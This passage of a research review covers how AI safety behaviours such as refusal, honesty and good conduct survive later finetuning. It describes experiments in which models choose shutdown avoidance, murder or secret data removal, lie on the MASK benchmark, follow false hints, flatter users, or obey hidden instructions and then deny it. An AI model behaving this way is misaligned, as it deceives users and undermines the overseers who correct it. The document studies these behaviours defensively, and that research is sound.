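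Li and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, taught them to refuse the poisoner's questions, and then finetuned them on harmless data. Afterwards, a model that had never seen the harmful facts still gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. It had learned that drug B leads to heart failure and could reverse that fact to answer the poisoner. When the harmful facts were rewritten as warnings instead of deleted, the rate was 62.0%.

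Removing every mention of an unsafe effect from the training data brought the rate of unsafe answers close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A model that has never read about heart failure can't name a drug that causes it, so the low rate isn't evidence that refusal survived.

Filtering is hard in this world because every harmful fact is the mirror image of a permitted one. A long laboratory protocol may have no such counterpart in ordinary chemistry texts. Li and colleagues cite several recent attempts to use filtering against abilities relevant to biological risks, where the dangerous material may be easier to separate.

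Filtering has no direct equivalent for behaviour. The developer wants the model to refuse, and leaving out training data would not teach it to.

Li and colleagues' own method instead trains the model in the habit of labelling each passage it writes as safe or unsafe, and stopping after an unsafe label. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a safety label after each one. The text ends after an unsafe label. In the artificial world, this model gave harmful answers 2.2% of the time after benign finetuning, and its accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

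They then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text with these labels, and it resisted both benign and harmful finetuning better than a model without them. However, they also added the labels to the post-training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from pretraining. The habit is also more like a toy behaviour than refusal is, because the labels have a fixed form and appear at regular intervals. Someone with the weights could deliberately finetune the model to stop writing them.

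### Stories about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to train the model on documents about how AI systems behave, on the theory that it will act as it expects an AI to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. About 1% of one model's text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a tempting situation and behaves well. Another model saw the same share of text showing AI systems behaving badly.

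Before post-training, each model chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios, where one action might give it more resources or help it avoid a shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model with bad examples 51%, and the model with good examples 9%. Since the two sets of documents were about the same size, the amount of extra data can't explain the gap between 51% and 9%. On a second set of scenarios that the documents hadn't drawn on, the good examples reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%.

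All the models then received the same post-training, on about two million conversations and some safety data. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%, so the advantage survived substantial further training. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so part of the benefit may come from training on any text about the topic.

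Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only during midtraining, the final tenth of training before post-training, gave most of the benefit. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing pretrained model, which takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. The result also suggests that the documents don't need to come especially early.

In this test, the model picks between two written actions, so the result isn't evidence about refusal. The training that followed was part of the developer's own process, not finetuning by a customer.

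In a later experiment, the effect didn't extend far beyond such questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same documents. OpenAI trained separate versions on good examples, bad examples or neither, then trained each in mathematics, coding and reasoning through finetuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

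On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the version with good examples and the one with bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. In one test of concern for human welfare, the version with bad examples did best. In tests where the model carried out tasks, such as coding problems it could solve only by cheating, average scores didn't differ significantly.

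The amount of training text may explain part of the difference between the studies. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, and Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion across pretraining and midtraining, roughly 16 times as many. OpenAI also points out that using other kinds of documents, or adding documents earlier in training, might work better. The reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers, changed behaviour in the realistic tests more than the documents did.

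The documents appeared to work best on the behaviour that was easiest to score, a choice between two written actions. A developer who relied on those questions would have expected an improvement in real tasks, but none appeared.

### Washing out an aligned model

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a similar kind of midtraining holds up under later benign finetuning. They compared two versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had learned, by imitating answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus, to answer in the spirit of a philosophy centred on impermanence, which is meant to make a model less attached to its own survival. Only one was first midtrained on documents about the philosophy.

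The later training, which the researchers call a *wash*, used ordinary questions with answers in Qwen's own words. Their measure of misbehaviour averages how often a model chose murder and how often it chose to remove data secretly. On this measure, the version without midtraining lost up to 88% of its improvement after the wash, and the midtrained version lost up to 39%.

The comparison rests on single runs, and it can't show whether the earlier timing or the extra material on the philosophy protected the midtrained version. Training on an equally long set of documents after the imitation training would help separate the two explanations.

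The average also combines two kinds of misbehaviour that had different results. In a separate measurement before the wash, midtraining had reduced the secret removal of data from 20.0% to 0%, but murder was more frequent with midtraining (8.7%) than without it (4.7%).

The wash may be harsher than most benign finetuning. Qwen's own answers come from a model without the philosophy, so training on them pulls the model back towards how it originally wrote. A customer's data would rarely resemble the original model's writing so closely. However, the wash removed most of the improvement in one version even though it used ordinary questions and contained no arguments for self-interest.

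Qwen's own answers had the opposite effect when De la Fuente and Conmy added them earlier. Training Qwen only to imitate Claude had cut its score on graduate-level science questions from about 70% to 48%. When they trained it on a mix of 9,963 examples from Claude and 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic questions, the score recovered to 68.7%, while the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over the two kinds, stayed at 4.0%.

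Adding Qwen's answers only after the imitation training brought the science score back up to 71.2%, but misbehaviour rose to 41%, about the level of the original model. The paper gives two murder rates for this version, 35% and 48%, both far above the 5.4% from mixing. This version and the mixed one came from separate series of runs, so the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain.

The one-step formula may explain why the order matters. In mixed training, regular examples from Claude correct any damage that Qwen's own answers do to the new behaviour. After the Claude examples end, any further damage goes uncorrected. De la Fuente and Conmy also report that a behaviour installed with mixed data survived a separate later wash better than one installed from Claude's answers alone. Mixing may therefore be a way to prepare starting weights, and it takes little extra work because the developer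 already has the model that writes the extra answers.

The model's ability after mixing depends on who writes those answers. The science score was 71.7% when Qwen wrote them, but 38.9% when another Claude model answered the same questions. Misbehaviour was about 1% in both cases, so testing only for misbehaviour would not have revealed the loss of ability.

The 15 planted behaviours on Llama lasted noticeably longer with full-weight finetuning than with LoRA, but in de la Fuente and Conmy's controlled comparison, the impermanence training lasted about equally well with either method. They describe these comparisons as suggestive, and most come from one run each.

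Their work also includes toy behaviours, though it does not test whether these survive later finetuning. They trained a small Qwen model to put the final answer to mathematics problems in a box, but it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When they began each training example with a statement that the model always boxes its answers, this rose to 94.5%. Giving reasons had already helped alignment training generalise, and here it helped a formatting habit generalise too. But even an irrelevant opening sentence raised the rate to 62.5%, so the content of the reason explains only part of the effect.

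Training on another model's answers also had similar effects for simpler and more serious behaviours. Imitating answers rewritten by a different model lowered the science score for models learning concern for animals or resistance to shutdown, as it did in the impermanence training. This is decent evidence that side effects on ability carry over between behaviours. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test whether the boxing habit survives later finetuning, which would have shown whether retention carries over too.

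### Making a correction last

Developers often discover a bad behaviour only after training has produced it. They then have to remove it in a way that survives further training, which amounts to preparing the starting weights late rather than early. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this kind of removal on two planted behaviours.

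In the first, a model cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a false hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher has picked option E. In the second, a model finetuned on insecure code gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a user says they're bored, for example, it may suggest taking expired medicine.

Their method, PEARL, builds on the finding that safety training often changes only the first few words of an answer. A model trained this way may refuse from a clean start but carry on with a harmful answer once it has begun one. PEARL trains it to recover:

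1. Collect bad answers from the misbehaving model.
2. Cut each one off at a random point.
3. Have the model continue from there, as well as from the original prompt.
4. Reward good continuations through reinforcement learning, without training the model on the bad opening.

He and colleagues compared PEARL with imitation of good answers and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They then tried to restore the behaviour with either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or new examples of the behaviour. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed a false hint on questions it could answer correctly without one. The rate was 70.3% before suppression.

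| Method | After suppression | After reasoning data | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Imitation kept 92% of its improvement after the reasoning data, and PEARL kept 97%, as measured by the retention formula. But cheating roughly doubled under all three methods, so PEARL's advantage against benign finetuning comes mostly from having suppressed cheating more to begin with. The difference in durability is clearer against the cheating examples, where PEARL kept 71% of its improvement and imitation kept 54%.

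With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, imitation resisted 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did. He et al. attribute this to the false hints being easy to target, since a developer can write examples that show exactly how to ignore them.

PEARL's lead was larger for the broadly harmful model, which has no single cue to target. Imitating safe answers reduced harmful replies from 29.5% to 3.8%, but retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8%. With PEARL, the rate started at 1.0% and stayed below 2% throughout. GRPO did worse than PEARL even when it sampled the same number of answers per prompt, so the bad openings themselves seem to help.

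He and colleagues came close to testing one protection method on both a toy behaviour and a safety behaviour. They used GPT-OSS-20B and the same three methods to study following false hints, which a script can detect, and giving harmful replies, which a judge must assess. PEARL performed best on both, so for this model the results on the simpler behaviour correctly predicted the best method for the other.

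It didn't predict how much each behaviour would return. The unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled cheating but hardly changed the rate of harmful replies. After imitation training, 2,000 examples of the original bad data raised cheating by about 30 percentage points and harmful replies by about three. But the cheating examples taught cheating directly, whereas the insecure code contained no harmful advice and could bring back harmful replies only through generalisation. The data used to suppress the two behaviours also differed, so these figures can't show that harmful replies are inherently easier to keep suppressed than cheating.

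## Honesty as the harder case

An answer is honest if it matches the model's beliefs, so judging honesty takes more than reading the answer. Reading is usually enough to tell whether a model has answered in French or refused a request.

### Honesty, accuracy and confession

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write $B$ for a model's belief and $S$ for its statement. A model lies if $S \neq B$ and it makes the statement to get someone to accept $S$ as true. It is inaccurate if $B$ is false. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether it is honest.

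Honesty also differs from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. An overconfident model is poorly calibrated but can still report its confidence honestly. Honesty differs from willingness to admit wrongdoing too, because a confession is honest only if the model believes it did what it confesses to.

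Finetuning can change whether a model's answer is honest without changing the answer. Suppose a user tells a model he's sure the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. A travel company then finetunes the model on its brochures, and when the user repeats his claim, the model agrees again. It may have known both times that the capital was Canberra and agreed to flatter him, in which case its honesty hasn't changed. Or the finetuning may have damaged its knowledge of geography, so that it flattered him the first time but made an honest mistake the second.

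When a model changes its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney, the cause is just as ambiguous. The model may have lost the fact, or it may have lost the tendency to state it when a user disagrees.

### Estimating what a model believes

MASK infers what a model believes from the answers it gives when it has no obvious reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that pressures the model to say something false and a neutral question about the same fact. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief. Another language model identifies the claim in each answer, and the final verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

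In tests from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of examples and GPT-4o in 45%. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy tests are a poor substitute for honesty tests.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. This complicates comparing scores from before and after finetuning. For example, a hypothetical model has beliefs about 80 of 100 facts and lies about 40 of them, so it scores 60%. Finetuning damages its knowledge, leaving it with beliefs about only 50 facts, and it lies about 25 of those. Its score rises to 75%, although it still lies in half the cases where it has a belief.

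Losing refusal can instead lower a model's honesty score. If a model used to avoid answering a loaded question and now answers it with a lie, its score falls, even if it was no more committed to the truth before.

### Why a label needs a claim about beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a statement this way, researchers must judge what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this is often hard to establish and may sometimes have no definite answer.

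One difficulty is that a false statement may be only a trained response. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has no view about what Alice will come to believe. To check, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what its listener knows.

Another is role-play. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The president asks whether there has been a breach, and the prompt gives the agent a reason to cover one up. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own ramrod posture and then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would count this as a lie, but the model may have treated the exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and all but one rated most categories of MASK prompt as much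 less plausible than real ones. They acknowledge that the question may have made the models more suspicious.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a role from MASK when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about its identity, then its statement "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

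An experimenter might try to avoid this problem by training a known belief into a model. The experimenter would still have to check whether the model holds the belief, which requires the same kind of questioning. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, questioning may no longer reveal it.

These problems make it hard to design a toy version of honesty. A script could check whether a model repeats a number from its instructions when a user asks for it. But the model could learn this as a fixed habit that might survive finetuning even while the model misled people about everything else.

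### When measurement errors distort retention

Retention compares honesty rates measured at three points in training, so errors in measuring honesty matter most when they change between those points. Let $p$ be the true share of honest answers. Suppose an evaluator correctly labels a share $a$ of honest answers and wrongly labels a share $b$ of dishonest answers as honest. The measured rate is

$$m = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

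In the retention formula, subtracting removes $b$ and dividing cancels $(a-b)$, so even a mediocre evaluator would give the right retention on average if its errors stayed the same throughout.

Finetuning can easily change those errors. Suppose a model's true honesty rate is 40% before honesty training, 80% after it, and still 80% after finetuning, so true retention is 100%. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the first two measured rates are 42% and 74%. If finetuning makes the model's answers terse and harder to interpret, $a$ might fall to 0.7. The last measured rate is then 58%, and measured retention is $(58-42)/(74-42)$, or 50%.

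The same thing could happen to a judge of refusals, but a script that recognises French would make few errors to begin with.

### Confessions with nothing to confess

Basani, Tan and Li found that an apparent gain in honesty came mostly from the model losing the behaviour they wanted it to confess to. They had trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey hidden instructions and deny doing so, using 43,000 examples with such instructions, 5,000 examples of denial and 430,000 ordinary chats. The trained model obeyed on 143 of 176 test prompts that contained an instruction, and confessed only once.

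They then applied *self-report finetuning*, a published method for making models more honest. It uses 770 examples based on general-knowledge questions. In half of them the model gives a wrong answer and then admits it, and in the other half it gives a correct answer and stands by it.

Afterwards, the model confessed on 103 of the 176 prompts (59%, up from under 1%). That increase overstates the gain in honesty, because the model now obeyed the hidden instruction on only 14 of the 176 prompts, so at least 89 of the confessions were about instructions it hadn't followed. It also confessed on 62 of 224 prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Many confessions were phrases like "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", so the model was repeating a formula it had learned for admitting factual errors.

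A second honesty dataset had a similar effect. After 4,000 examples, the model confessed about 90% of the time, but it obeyed and then confessed only about 12% of the time. It nearly always confessed whether or not it had obeyed, so its confessions are hardly evidence of honesty.

An evaluator measuring how well honesty survives finetuning should count a confession only when the model has done what it confesses to. A copy finetuned on ordinary data is also a useful comparison, because finetuning on Alpaca alone removed this model's hidden behaviour about as thoroughly as honesty training did.

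Ordinary data can also seem to improve honesty in models that weren't built for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) finetuned two Qwen models on various datasets to make them more honest. Alpaca, which isn't about honesty, produced high honesty scores, but a version with answers written by DeepSeek scored about the same as no finetuning. The paper suggests that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values, in which case the gain depended on who wrote the answers.

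### Honesty scores after ordinary finetuning

The most direct measurements come from control runs in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models finetuned on wrong answers often became less honest. The control runs finetuned models only on ordinary or correct answers, then tested them on three categories of MASK. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises them, "provided facts" tests whether the model misleads a user about facts it was privately given, "disinformation" tests whether it writes misinformation on request, and "statistics" tests whether it invents or manipulates figures. The table gives honesty scores before and after finetuning, and higher is better.

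| Model | Finetuning data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 48% → 63% | 48% → 42% | 71% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct code | 59% → 43% | 44% → 45% | 50% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct maths | 59% → 63% | 44% → 47% | 50% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Good medical advice | 59% → 74% | 44% → 86% | 50% → 15% |

Benign finetuning affected honesty differently across categories, and averaging the categories would have hidden most of the changes. Scores on provided facts mostly rose, while scores on statistics fell by more than half every time. The statistics score also fell in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 54% to between 15% and 20%.

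The scores don't show why honesty fell. The models may have become more willing to lie about figures. Or they may previously have avoided these requests and begun to carry them out after training on thousands of examples of compliance, in which case the lower honesty scores would reflect a loss of refusal. Hu and colleagues give only the scores, without separate counts of evasive answers.

One result suggests the scores should be interpreted cautiously. Training Qwen2.5-7B on severely wrong medical advice raised its disinformation score from 44% to 98%. The higher score probably doesn't mean the model became more honest. Its answers may have become too vague to count as lies, or it may have come to believe its false statements.

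Small amounts of bad data had a clearer effect. When Hu and colleagues added 2% bad medical advice to the Alpaca data, Llama scored 43% on provided facts, compared with 63% after finetuning on Alpaca alone. A customer could easily include that much without noticing.

### Admitting ignorance

Honesty in a broader sense includes saying "I don't know". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Afterwards the model was much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. The likely reason resembles the one for refusal, since a dataset in which every question is answered contains no examples of declining.

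The model seems to have kept the ability to recognise unanswerable questions. Further training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost honesty within 60 updates. Shi and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the original model, and it still worked well on the finetuned one. The quick recovery resembles that of refusal after ten safety examples, and together with the probe result it suggests that finetuning can suppress honesty without destroying the ability it depends on.

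The probe is weaker evidence than the recovery. Many of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, so the probe may detect that a question is odd, whether or not the model knows it can't answer. Similarly, probes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) separated honest from dishonest conditions better after finetuning, but the paper says this alone doesn't prove that finetuning strengthened a representation of honesty.

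Shi and colleagues' results also show how a measure of admitting ignorance can go wrong. One of their measures, the F1 score, combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often it is right to decline. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%$$

On one test, mixing examples of "I don't know" into the finetuning data raised the F1 score from 57% to 67%. But the model declined unanswerable questions only two percentage points more often than answerable ones, compared with 23 points for the model without the extra examples. It had mostly learned to decline everything, though it would have looked more honest judged by F1 score alone.

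Their own method repairs a model after finetuning by restoring some weights to their original values. It therefore helps whoever runs the finetuning, but it doesn't prepare the starting weights to resist finetuning.

### Warmth and false agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured honesty-related behaviour and refusal under the same finetuning. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content, then finetuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about seven percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

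The increase in errors looks like *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but only about four points of it are specific to users with false beliefs. A loss of general ability doesn't explain the rest, because scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed in most of the models. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold tone. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a three-point rise, so the warmth seems to have caused the increase.

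The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who tested only refusal would have concluded that this finetuning was safe. The comparison is uneven because the refusal test uses blunt requests that are easy to recognise. The study also didn't check whether the models still believed the right answer when they agreed with the wrong one, so some of the errors may not have been dishonest.

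### Training honesty before the finetuner arrives

OpenAI's work on beneficial traits comes closest to testing whether a developer can prepare a model to stay honest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness about uncertainty. They had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in areas such as health and law. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant earns a reward for retracting the citation.

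These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model used the same compute but only standard data. The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, including MASK, and scored nine percentage points higher on average across all 53. Training on only health conversations still made the model less deceptive in tests unrelated to health. When the researchers kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

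Trait training also raised the refusal rate on the alignment evaluations from 13% to 24%. Because MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, the extra refusals could account for some of the improvement on MASK. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

They then tried to undo the good behaviour by prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health and mental health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. This shows resistance to prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

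Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested later finetuning, by training models to give bad medical advice. Scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 in the model with trait training and by 0.36 in a model without it. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by nearly the same amount, 0.31 and 0.35. Trait training therefore seems to have limited how far the bad behaviour spread, but hardly protected the medical answers that the finetuning targeted directly.

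However, the model without trait training in this test was an earlier version that had not been through the reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced the same resistance. None of the five measures they used after finetuning was a dedicated honesty test, though they had used MASK earlier in the study. They also didn't finetune on harmless data.

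These results don't show whether trained honesty survives finetuning. Nobody seems to have tested either curvature shaping or simulated finetuning on honesty, and the work on midtraining measured choices between actions, not whether models state what they believe. Whether an initialisation method can protect honesty is therefore untested, and the lack of a positive result isn't evidence that such methods fail.
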